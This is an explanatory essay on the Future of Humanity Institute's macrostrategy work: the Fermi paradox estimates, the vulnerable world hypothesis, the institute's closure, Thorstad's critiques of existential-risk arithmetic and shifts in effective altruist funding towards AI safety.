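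Sandberg and his co-authors then applied this idea to the real equation in two ways. In the first, they collected published estimates of each term and recombined them at random. In the second, they chose their own range for each term based on current science.

| | Published estimates recombined | The authors' own ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Mean *N* | 53 million | 27 million |
| Median *N* | 100 | 0.32 |
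| Chance that we are alone in the galaxy | 30% | 52% |
| Chance that we are alone in the observable universe | 10% | 38% |

Most of the uncertainty in the second method comes from the origin of life. Nobody knows how much suitable chemical material a young planet has, or how often it turns into something that can evolve. Sandberg and colleagues optimistically centred their estimate on one origin of life per habitable planet, but gave it a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. Even with the most optimistic published value for every other term, they found a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy.

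A critic could object that such a wide range almost guarantees the result. The recombined estimates partly address this, since they still give 30% without using that range. But they measure how much scientists disagree, and scientists can all be too confident or share the same mistake.

These figures don't account for the fact that nobody has detected any aliens. Including it raises the chance that we are alone in the galaxy from 52% to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on the evidence used. A fruitless search of 1,000 stars for signals barely changes the chance. The absence of any alien settlement near us raises it to 99.6%, but only if civilisations can and do spread between stars.

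The argument matters for macrostrategy because of the Great Filter, Hanson's name for whatever stops lifeless matter from turning into civilisations that spread through space. Humanity has already passed the main obstacle if it is the origin of life, but still faces it if civilisations usually destroy themselves. Bostrom had argued in 2008 that people should hope to find no life elsewhere, since finding it would suggest that life starts easily and that the danger lies ahead.

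According to Sandberg and colleagues, the fact that we have seen no aliens is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. The lifetime of civilisations is uncertain by about eight orders of magnitude, but the origin of life is uncertain by far more, so the rarity of life is the more likely explanation. In their calculations, seeing no aliens reduces the median estimate for the fraction of planets with life by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, and the median estimate for the lifetime of civilisations by a factor of about two at most.

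This could change a decision for someone who had raised their estimate of extinction risk because we see no signs of alien civilizations. They should lower it again, and might then spend less on preventing extinction. But most of the case for working on existential risk rests on particular dangers such as AI and engineered pandemics, so few donors would have to change their giving.

Sandberg thinks the result strengthens the case for space agencies to look for independently evolved life in the solar system. Finding some would show that life starts easily and remove much of the uncertainty on which the argument depends. Sandberg and colleagues accept that their conclusion about extinction could fail if uncertainty about the past steps that led to humanity fell below seven orders of magnitude.

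### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The Fermi paper removed one reason to expect disaster, but Bostrom's best-known macrostrategy paper of the period, *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), proposed another. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided a black one by luck rather than careful policy.

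To show what one might look like, he imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Other physicists would have rediscovered the method, so governments could not have kept it secret for long, and they could not have removed every piece of glass and metal from the world. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make, but nobody knew that beforehand.

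The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

- states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes;
- no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict;
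- people and states have varied motives, including a few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means that at least 15% of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom set this threshold far below existential catastrophe because he thought that even people who distrust surveillance or world government might accept them to prevent destruction on that scale.

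He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Surveillance and policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors have an incentive to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Global governance |
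| 2b | Very many people have an incentive to do slight harm that adds up to devastation | Global warming of 15 or 20°C instead of 3°C | Global governance, sometimes with stronger policing |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, so even people who cooperate well decide to use it | A physics experiment that converts the Earth into strange matter | More caution, if everyone exercises it |

Physicists consider the strange-matter accident extremely unlikely, but experts have missed hidden dangers before. American scientists predicted that the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 would yield 6 megatons, with a range of 4 to 8. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. Fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1942, scientists had also calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and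 they correctly concluded that it would not.

Bostrom argues that making people less destructive would do surprisingly little to reduce the danger from individuals. He thinks more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction and impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people today. Halving that number would cut the risk by perhaps 5% or 10%.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose there are 10,000 such people, and that nobody knows how many it would take to devastate civilisation. The number is equally likely to be 1–10, 10–100, 100–1,000 or 1,000–10,000, with the probability spread evenly on a logarithmic scale within each range. Reducing the 10,000 people to 5,000 prevents devastation only if the number needed is between 5,000 and 10,000. The probability of that is

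log₁₀(2) / 4 = 0.301 / 4 = 0.075, or 7.5%.

Stopping all technological development would be unrealistic and, by Bostrom's own definition, an existential catastrophe. That leaves much stronger policing and global governance as the only general protection. He imagines everyone wearing a necklace with cameras and microphones, which AI would monitor for signs of an attack. He estimates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output.

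Bostrom does not recommend this system. He regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question and thinks only that nobody should be confident it is false. In the paper he barely discusses the dangers of surveillance and world government, which he considers serious and already well known. He adds one reason to favour these measures, and its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the world is vulnerable.

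Some invented numbers show when that reason could reverse a decision. Suppose that devastation would cost 1,000 units and that strong surveillance and global governance would prevent it 80% of the time. They would also add a 5% chance of a lasting tyranny that costs 2,000 units. If *p* is the probability that devastation will otherwise happen, building the system is worth

0.8 × 1,000 × *p* − 0.05 × 2,000 = 800*p* − 100.

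The system does more good than harm if *p* is above 12.5%. If the chance of tyranny is 30% instead of 5%, *p* must be above 75%. The paper gives neither probability, so a government could accept the whole argument and still not know whether to build the system.

The low threshold for devastation also weakens the argument for anyone who follows Maxipok. Humanity could recover from losing 15% of its population. A world government that permanently ended political progress might destroy most of humanity's potential, and so be an existential catastrophe. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run would therefore need evidence that the system prevents disasters much worse than those in the definition. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

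The paper is more useful for smaller decisions. Bostrom suggests that companies make DNA to order in a few closely monitored facilities, instead of selling DNA synthesis machines to anyone who wants one. He also advises scientists not to work on enriching uranium with lasers, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for bombs being easier to build. These measures have few drawbacks, so they can be worthwhile even if the hypothesis is probably false.

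He also argues against waiting for a clear threat, because a surveillance system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might allow only days to respond. But if the system were built in advance, a despot could use it for years, even if no black ball ever appeared.

### Trajectories and grand futures

Other macrostrategists at the institute studied the future as a whole. One question was whether to treat it as a sum of separate events or as a path through many possible states. Researchers who met in Gothenburg in 2017 reviewed the case for thinking about paths, which they called long-term trajectories. Ord later developed a framework for comparing these trajectories and used it to ask, for example, whether humanity should speed up or delay its progress.

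The group also asked whether a civilisation could survive indefinitely by keeping backups, and found that the number of backups could grow surprisingly slowly. Suppose that each copy of an archive has a 10% chance of perishing in any century, independently of the others, and that people replace lost copies as long as one survives. With two copies, the chance of losing both is 1% a century, so the archive will eventually disappear. Now suppose people keep two copies for one century, three for the next two centuries, four for the next four, and so on. The total chance of ever losing everything is at most

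1 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.001 + 4 × 0.0001 + … = 0.0125, or 1.25%.

After a million centuries they would need only 21 copies. The model could help someone planning seed banks or refuges, but its assumption that copies are destroyed independently is doubtful, because a war or a hostile AI could attack every copy at once.

In the institute's last years, Sandberg expanded this work into a programme called Grand Futures. It used physics to work out the limits of what any civilisation could achieve, such as how much matter and energy it could ever reach. When he wrote his history in 2024, most of the results were in an unpublished book.

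### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy stopped the institute from hiring and raising funds. Sandberg writes that this freeze and the faculty's limited capacity for hiring left a large part of the 2018 grant unspent, but he gives no figure. The faculty sometimes negotiated exceptions to the hiring ban, and Open Philanthropy lists a further grant of about $3.1 million for the research scholars in 2021. Even so, senior researchers and most of the younger ones gradually left, and by June 2022 the number of staff had fallen back to its 2017 level.

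The Future of Humanity Institute blamed the faculty. Its closing statement refers to "increasing administrative headwinds", and Sandberg describes gradual suffocation by bureaucracy. Staff joked about a unit called "the Oxford", equal to 308 emails, the number it took to get access to one small grant that the university had already approved. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a donor offered to pay for worldwide forecasts of further waves, but the university's procedures made the money too difficult to accept.

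Ough's reporting suggests that the institute had also been difficult for its host faculty to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work there, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". The institute had grown larger than the faculty and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. It prioritized ideas that might improve the world over the papers in leading journals that the faculty valued. The Global Priorities Institute, which worked on related questions in a more conventional academic style, outlasted it in the same faculty.

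Bostrom was also a source of trouble. In his resignation letter of August 2021, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised him for delegating badly and neglecting relations with the university. In January 2023 Bostrom published a 1996 email in which he had made racist remarks, and apologised for it. The university suspended him while it investigated. That August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology was sincere. Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, called the institute's work "eugenics on steroids", as Cherwell's *Institute accused of 'eugenics on steroids' shut down by Oxford University* reports.

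In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed the following April. A university spokesperson called the decision difficult in a statement to Cherwell and thanked the researchers for an important contribution. The university answered Ough's detailed questions only with a general statement that it regularly reviews how it organises research. Bostrom told Ough that the reason he was given was a lack of capacity to manage the institute and that the university denied any connection with the email, and Oxford has not contradicted his account.

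The freeze began more than two years before the email became public, so the email cannot explain it, though it may have made a rescue less likely. The university has not disclosed why the faculty imposed the freeze, how it reached the decision on contracts, or why plans to move the institute to another department failed. Ough reports that staff suspected the Faculty of Philosophy of blocking a transfer to physics.

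### Sandberg's assessment

Sandberg worked at the institute for most of its existence and based his history partly on comments from colleagues. He admits that it is neither complete nor unbiased.

He thinks its greatest strength was patience. Its researchers worked on neglected topics for years before other academics took them seriously, and he concludes that stable funding with few conditions is more valuable than a large sum. He also credits the mix of disciplines, and administrators who understood the research well enough to take part in it. These claims are plausible but hard to test, because he has no similar institute without these advantages for comparison.

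His main criticism is that the institute invested too little in its relationship with the faculty. Several times it seriously misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages, and it kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. These criticisms are more convincing than his praise, because an insider has little reason to invent such failures and Cotton-Barratt had made similar criticisms in 2021, when the institute could still have acted on them.

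Sandberg is cautious about whether anyone could build another institute like it. One former member told him that it had depended on a few rare people and their intellectual culture, and that an administrator who copied the structure would miss what had made it work.

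## Cases in which a crucial consideration changed effective altruists' priorities

Effective altruists are most likely to act on the institute's ideas, because many will redirect their giving or change jobs if an argument convinces them. Five of their debates come close to what Bostrom meant by a crucial consideration. They concern whether to speed up technology or make it safer, whether AI is mainly a help or a danger, which beings matter morally, when to spend money, and whether to aim for humanity's survival or for a better future.

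When priorities change after an argument appears, the change may have another cause. Events may have made the same conclusion obvious, or a large funder may have changed its priorities and led others to do the same. The argument is the most likely explanation when people acted on it before they had any other reason to.

### How far money and careers have moved

In Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series Cause Prioritization*, 42% of the effective altruists surveyed had changed their main cause since joining the movement. Of these, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and 54% had moved towards the long-term future and reducing catastrophic risks. So about 23% of the whole sample (0.42 × 0.54) had moved towards the long-term future.

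Global health and poverty was clearly first in the 2015 survey, but by 2024 respondents rated AI risk about equally high. Different people answer each year, so some of this change may come from people joining and leaving the movement. The 2019 figures avoid that problem because they describe how individuals' priorities changed.

Donations are more concentrated than opinions. *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) roughly estimates where a network of more than 70 organisations sent donations in 2025. The largest of these organisations is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025.

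| Share of money in 2025 | Whole network | Coefficient Giving | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global health | 50% | 35% | 70% |
| Global catastrophic risks | 30% | 50% | 10% |
| Animal welfare | 10% | 10% | 5% |

Across the network, the share of funding for catastrophic risks rose from about 20% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Among everyone except Coefficient Giving, it fell from about 20% to 10%. Coefficient Giving therefore accounts for the whole increase, and its decisions explain the recent totals better than any change of mind among ordinary donors.

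Older comparisons are less reliable. *Historical EA funding data 2025 update* first concluded that total funding had fallen steadily since 2022, then withdrew that conclusion after adding grants that had been missing from public databases.

### From faster progress to safety

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, his paper on speed and safety in settling space, calculated how much good humanity loses by waiting. He took the Virgo Supercluster, our local group of galaxy clusters, to contain 10¹³ stars. He assumed that advanced technology could draw 10⁴² computer operations per second from each star, and that simulating a human mind takes about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then support

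10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds.

If each mind lives for a century, delaying settlement by a century means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or roughly 10²⁹ for each second of delay. For readers who doubt that computers could run minds, Bostrom also gave a figure that assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star. Even then, more than 10¹³ lives are lost per second. On these numbers, bringing settlement forward by one second would do more good than almost any charity.

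A short equation gives the general form of his argument for putting safety before speed. Suppose that a settled future would last *T* years, that humanity has a probability *p* of reaching it, and that extra caution raises this probability by one percentage point but delays settlement by *D* years. Caution breaks even when

(*p* + 0.01) × (*T* − *D*) = *p* × *T*, which gives *D* = 0.01 × *T* / (*p* + 0.01).

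Since *p* + 0.01 cannot exceed 1, *D* is at least 1% of *T*. Galaxies last for billions of years, and even if *T* is only one billion years, reducing risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of at least 10 million years. The number of lives per second cancels out of the equation, so a reader can reject the figure of 10²⁹ and still accept the conclusion, provided that the future would be very long.

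The argument does not apply to utilitarians who consider only people who already exist or will exist regardless of what we do. For them, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a disaster on a scale comparable to poverty and disease. If some living people might survive to enjoy a future in space, faster progress also becomes valuable, because they would die of old age first if progress were slow. Bostrom developed a version of this exception in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence.

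This argument probably changed minds. Bostrom published it before he had an institute and long before any AI system had alarmed the public, so his early colleagues had little reason besides arguments to choose existential risk. The evidence about donors is weaker, because Open Philanthropy had been funding work on AI safety since 2015, and new grants and jobs can also attract people to a cause. The recent boom in AI cannot explain the moves that Rethink Charity counted, since they had happened by 2019, three years before the release of ChatGPT.

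### Thorstad's objections

David Thorstad accepts the utilitarian framework and attacks the sums. His *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which each century of human life has the same value, *v*, and humanity faces the same risk of extinction, *r*, in every century. The expected value of the future is then

*v* × (1 − *r*) / *r*.

If *r* is 20%, a level that many people who worry about extinction find plausible, the whole future is worth only four centuries. Now suppose that somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*, and survival is worth *v* / *r*, so the gain is

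(*f* × *r*) × (*v* / *r*) = *f* × *v*.

In a more dangerous world, there is more risk to remove but a shorter future to save, and the two effects cancel exactly. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, and that value is not astronomical.

Reducing this century's risk is worth more if later centuries are more valuable, but the increase is largest when the usual risk per century is low. If value grows with the square of time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth almost 50,000 centuries like ours when the usual risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 when it is 20%. Making the cut permanent helps surprisingly little. If every century has the same value, reducing a 20% risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of one century.

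Thorstad finds one good way to reconcile high risk now with an enormous future. Risk could stay high for a few centuries, which he calls the time of perils, and then fall to a very low level. The table shows the value, in centuries, of a 10% cut in this century's risk if the risk is 20% during the time of perils.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
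|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, the person should spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, they will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time they have.

Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far, so soon. Better international cooperation would help, but some countries already contain more than 5% of humanity, so uniting one of them with the rest of the world would enlarge the population its leaders care about by a factor of 20 at most. The time of perils hypothesis requires risk to fall by much more. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they do on clean air. Thorstad replies that technology, more than consumption, causes the worst risks,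 and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push one towards it. However, he sets aside the possibility that a well-controlled superintelligence would manage all the other dangers, which is a serious gap for anyone who expects such a system this century.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) applies similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's estimate that a 10⁻⁸ cut in risk is worth a hundred million lives counts every life in the next billion years, or 10 million centuries. Humanity has even a 10⁻⁸ chance of lasting that long only if the risk per century is below about 1.8 in a million, roughly 100,000 times lower than 20%. A cut that sounds tiny can therefore require an enormous improvement in safety that future generations would have to sustain.

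Another of his examples is a proposal to spend $250 billion on reducing the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie put 10¹⁶ years of future life at stake. With a 2% chance of such a catastrophe per century, the spending saves

0.01 × 0.02 × 10¹⁶ = 2 × 10¹² years of life, at about 13 cents each.

But if humanity faces a total risk of 20% per century, it can expect only about 5 × 10¹² more years of life even after surviving this century. If the spending makes only this century safer, it saves

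0.01 × 0.02 × 5 × 10¹² = 10⁹ years of life, at $250 each.

Good global health charities save a year of life for about $100, so the ranking reverses.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that longtermists assume people will fill whatever space they can. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. The demographers Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. Their projection extrapolates a few decades of data far into the future, and Thorstad asks readers to treat it as uncertain.

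Defenders of longtermism reply that someone unsure which model is right should average over all of them. Suppose a person is 99% confident in the simple model, where a 10% cut is worth a tenth of a century. The remaining 1% goes to a future in which the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then falls to one in a million per century, so that the same cut is worth about 16,000 centuries. The average is about

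0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 16,000 = 160 centuries.

The reply works if people maximise expected value, but the case for safety then depends on an outcome they consider very unlikely, as Tarsney also found. The reply also changes the practical goal from preventing one disaster to reaching a state in which disasters stop happening, because nearly all the value comes from reaching that state.

A poster on the EA Forum asked in *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* whether any leading longtermist organisation had answered Thorstad. The main replies defended a narrower claim from another debate, that watching for asteroids does more than twice as much long-term good as the best global health charity does in the short term. But a commenter objected that if AI is as dangerous as most longtermists think, astronomers may have only a few decades before it makes their work irrelevant.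 This repeats Thorstad's point about background risk, and no one in the thread refuted it.

*Should longtermists recommend hastening* accepts longtermists' values but rejects their decision theory, arguing that people should give extra weight to worse outcomes. If some possible futures contain terrible suffering on a vast scale, giving them enough extra weight could make survival look like a bad gamble.

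### AI as a help and as a danger

Anyone who thinks humanity's problems are too hard for human minds has a reason to want better minds, whether biological or artificial. The Future of Humanity Institute's early work on enhancement fits this view. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom mentions a "singularity", a sudden acceleration of technology, as a way people alive today might survive to enjoy the resources of space.

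He and his colleagues already knew that AI might also be dangerous. Sandberg recalls that they had discussed this for many years, but AI was only one of several topics at their 2008 conference on catastrophic risks. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk in general, but its chapter on AI grew longer than planned and eventually became *Superintelligence*. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and hired the technical safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey in 2011 and 2012.

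The new consideration was that intelligence is good only if it serves good aims. Enhancement makes people who already have human motives more capable, whereas a self-improving AI could become far more capable while pursuing other aims, too quickly for anyone to correct it. On this argument, making machines smarter could be disastrous even if making people smarter was beneficial.

Inside the institute, the argument probably prompted the change in direction, since staff made the change before the breakthroughs in neural networks that began in 2012. A partial alternative explanation is that the European grant for research on enhancement had ended in 2008, which made the subject easier to drop.

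Events have played a larger part in changing priorities among effective altruists more widely. But Open Philanthropy began supporting AI safety in 2015, when very few philanthropists took it seriously, so arguments must explain most of its early grants. One of these grants gave $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project whose first cohort had five fellows. The project is now MATS, a training programme that runs several cohorts of about 100 people a year and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

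The recent growth in funding came after AI had visibly improved. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that grants for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025. He at first doubted that the work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought. He writes that he expected progress to slow each year, was wrong each time, and came to see fast progress as the default. Better models had also made useful experiments possible, so there was more research to fund.

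Coefficient Giving now also uses *Project Tailwind* to invite founders to start ambitious AI safety organisations that it could fund. Another large donor, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has concentrated even more heavily on AI, which received 86% of its 2025 grants according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*.

Effective altruists did not have to abandon older causes for AI safety to grow. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving made its largest grant yet to the Against Malaria Foundation, for net campaigns in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (Against Malaria Foundation, *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

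People can now reach the same priority without any premise about the distant future. The experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%. For a world of 8 billion people, that is 240 million expected deaths, and Thorstad's objections do not affect this figure.

It is less clear that the new priority has reduced the danger. Someone who becomes convinced that AI is the most important technology in history may decide to build it. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that two founders of the AI company Anthropic, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, bonded as doctoral students over the question of which charitable causes do the most good. If such people made AI safer but also made it arrive sooner, part of their work conflicts with Bostrom's preference for a slower arrival.

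### Who counts

Effective altruists who start with human poverty often encounter the argument that suffering matters regardless of species. A donor who accepts it has to compare charities for people with campaigns for hens and pigs. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, hired Lewis Bollard in 2015 to lead its grants for farm animals. It estimates that its grants have since improved the lives of more than 3 billion animals, mostly because grantees persuaded companies to change conditions in their supply chains. Philosophers had known the argument for counting animals for decades, so a funder's decision to act on it explains the timing of the change better than a new idea does.

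Wild animals raise a harder question because there are far more of them. In a stable population, each breeding pair leaves on average two offspring that survive to breed. If a pair of fish produces 10,000 young, about 9,998 die before breeding, many soon after hatching. If those young can suffer, and their short lives contain more pain than pleasure, then protecting more habitat could increase suffering. Someone who counts only well-being would then consider conservation harmful rather than beneficial. But nobody knows whether a newly hatched fish feels anything, and trying to help one species may harm others that eat it or compete with it.

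Effective altruists' opinions have changed more than their funding here. In 2024, they somewhat agreed, on average, that ants have more than a 10% chance of being able to feel something like pain, and were neutral about whether the chance exceeds 50%. Those who took this possibility more seriously also gave animal welfare a higher priority, though concern for animals may have made them more open to the idea. Animal welfare still received only about 10% of the money in 2025, and the achievements its largest funder reports are on farms.

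The largest possible change comes from counting digital minds. In Bostrom's calculation, the supercluster could hold 10³⁸ simulated minds but only 10²³ biological people, so counting simulated minds raises the stakes by a factor of 10¹⁵. Effective altruists remain divided about whether most of the future's expected value lies in digital minds. In 2024 they were mildly sceptical on average, and a sizeable group strongly rejected the idea.

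AI companies have begun to act on a more modest version of the concern. Anthropic announced a research programme on the welfare of its models in April 2025, and that August it let some versions of Claude end conversations with persistently abusive users. Philosophers deserve some credit for raising the issue years earlier, but companies had no practical reason to consider it until they were selling systems that could discuss their own apparent feelings with customers.

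Such conversations are poor evidence, since a model trained on human writing can produce convincing talk about feelings whether or not it has any. If people wrongly dismiss the interests of AI systems, they might mistreat enormous numbers of them. Crediting AI systems with interests they don't have could also be a serious mistake, because people might then hesitate to test, restrict or shut down a dangerous system, and AI safety depends partly on those measures.

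### When to act

In 2019 William MacAskill doubted the "hinge of history" hypothesis that we live at an unusually influential time, and so should spend now. If humanity lasts for 10,000 centuries and we know nothing else, the chance that ours is the most influential is 1 in 10,000. Even strong evidence can leave this probability low. If the rapid progress of AI were 1,000 times more likely to happen in the most influential century than in any other, it would raise the odds from about 1:10,000 to about 1:10, a probability of only 9%.

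MacAskill also argued that a donor could do more good by investing money for wiser people to spend later. He reasoned that people today understand how to influence the long-term future much better than people did in 1600, and that future generations will probably understand it better still.

Andreas Mogensen replied that MacAskill's definition of an influential time was ambiguous, and criticised both arguments. Another problem with treating all centuries as equally likely candidates is that only people who live early can affect everything that follows, including whether anything follows at all. The donor's decision depends on how the present compares with the few decades or centuries for which a fund could realistically last, not on whether this century is the most influential of 10,000.

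This debate also affects the dispute about extinction. The time of perils hypothesis, which is the best defence of the claim that reducing extinction risk now has astronomical value, implies that the next few centuries are exceptionally important. Anyone who finds MacAskill's doubt convincing should therefore be less confident in that claim.

The financial case for waiting comes from compound growth. At a real return of 5% a year, $1 million becomes

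1,000,000 × 1.05¹⁰⁰ ≈ $131 million after a century.

But wars, governments or careless trustees may destroy or divert the fund. If the chance of that is 2% a year, the fund has only a 13% chance of surviving, and the expected amount falls to about $17 million. If advanced AI settles the most important questions within ten years, the money will have grown by only 63% and may arrive too late to be useful.

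The argument for patience has had little visible effect on total giving. Founders Pledge, a charity for entrepreneurs, opened a fund for long-term saving in 2021, but the biggest donors are spending faster. Coefficient Giving increased its grants by more than half in 2025, to over $1 billion, and its main donor wants to speed up further. Berger cites cuts in government aid and good opportunities created by new technologies, and the organisation now has a team preparing for the possibility that transformative AI arrives soon. These funders are spending quickly in response to events, and nothing in their plans suggests that they first refuted MacAskill's argument.

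A new group of donors has to save for now. Pollard reports that Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders plan to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of theirs until spring 2027. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely AI companies are to lose 80% of their value within two years. A commenter on a draft cited an AI model's estimate of 10% and thought the real chance was higher. A 10% chance of an 80% loss is an expected loss of 8%.

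This loss may matter less for AI safety than it seems, because a crash would probably mean that AI was advancing more slowly and there was less urgent safety work to fund. AI shares are worth most when AI is advancing fastest, which is also when donors most want to spend on safety. But Coefficient Giving has promised the Against Malaria Foundation future shares from its AI and biosecurity investments, and if those companies fail, just as many children will need malaria nets.

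### Survival or quality

Most work on existential risk aims to ensure that humanity has a future. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays from the research group Forethought, argues that improving that future deserves comparable priority. A simple model divides expected value into two factors,

EV ≈ *S* × *F*,

where *S* is the chance of surviving and *F* is how good the future will be if we do, as a fraction of the best achievable. Suppose that *S* is 80% and *F* is 10%. The expected value is then 0.08. Removing all risk of extinction would raise it to 0.10, whereas doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 0.16.

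The argument depends on *F* being low, which is surprising if one imagines a peaceful, rich and healthy world. MacAskill argues that on most plausible moral views even such a world would miss almost all of its potential. One way this could happen is through the accumulation of modest faults. If the value of a civilisation is the product of ten factors, such as how it treats animals and how it uses the resources of space, and it achieves 80% on each, the result is

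0.8¹⁰ = 0.107, or about 11%.

He does not expect society to converge on the best futures by default. Groups with different values could trade and compromise, which makes very good outcomes more achievable, but he still expects the default outcome to fall far short of the best.

An opponent can reject how this model measures value. If a second galaxy full of happy people adds little to the first, a comfortable world on a few planets already captures most of the possible value. On that view, *F* is high and survival deserves most of the attention. *F* could also be negative, if the future contains more suffering than happiness. Raising *S* by preventing extinction would then make things worse.

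A more practical doubt is whether anyone can deliberately improve a distant civilisation. Extinction is permanent, but reforms fade and later generations change their minds. Thorstad has raised this objection to longtermism in general, and a commenter in the *Is there actually a standard or convincing response to David* thread discusses one of his examples. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s, which suggests that even atomic bombs can have surprisingly short-lived effects. The commenter replies that the cities may have fallen about ten years behind their earlier path and stayed behind, in which case the effect never ended. The population recovery is consistent with both explanations.

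MacAskill answers that several plausible near-term events would have lasting and predictable effects on how good the future is, and *Beyond Existential Risk* argues the same. His reply is stronger for events that would fix institutions in place than for gradual cultural change. Showing that the effects would last is also not enough, because someone who is clueless about which values are best could lock in the wrong ones.

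It is too early to see an effect on grants. Funders generally report their spending by risk or by beneficiary, and Moore's figures have no category for work on the quality of the future. *Better Futures* also presents its approach as a complement to preventing catastrophe, so it calls for donors to rebalance their giving rather than reverse it. Some projects serve both aims. Preventing a small group from using AI to seize permanent power could improve the future as well as reduce existential risk, so a donor who already funds this work could accept the whole argument without moving that money.

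## Global priorities research as the academic successor

From 2018, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy housed both the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which worked on many of the same questions. GPI studied how to do the most good and tried to interest other academics in the subject. Its founding director was Hilary Greaves, the philosopher who distinguished simple from complex cluelessness. Luke Ding, Shamil Chandaria and Open Philanthropy gave money for its opening, according to the University of Oxford's *New Global Priorities Institute opens*.

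GPI called its subject global priorities research. *GPI's research agenda* defines this as research into the issues raised by the question of what we should do with limited resources "if our aim is to do the most good". The definition doesn't mention the long term, so it covers a comparison of two malaria programmes by the lives they save this year. Bostrom's definition of macrostrategy leaves such comparisons out. The two subjects still overlap heavily, because anyone who counts all future people equally soon has to consider the long-term effects of each option.

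### What GPI kept and what it changed

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) chose its questions in much the same way as FHI. According to its website, it favoured projects that ordinary academic research was unlikely to produce and that addressed "the most crucial considerations" for someone trying to do good. GPI's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) expresses the hope of discovering further crucial considerations about which beings are conscious. One candidate is hidden experiences, which a person or animal would have without being able to report them. In Bostrom's terms, this is only a component of a crucial consideration, because it would change someone's priorities only in combination with a view about whose experiences matter and a project that affects them.

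The main change was in how researchers stated their questions. At FHI, a researcher could start from a question and borrow methods from any field. GPI's researchers usually divided such a question into parts that specialists in one field could answer and publish in that field's journals. At first these fields were philosophy and economics, but the economist Eva Vivalt, who became director in 2023, planned to add psychology and more empirical economics. Vivalt explained in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she had once collected studies of malaria nets, deworming drugs and cash transfers to find out which worked best, but the results varied a lot. She reasoned that if effects are hard to predict in such a well-studied area, they must be even harder to predict where there is less evidence.

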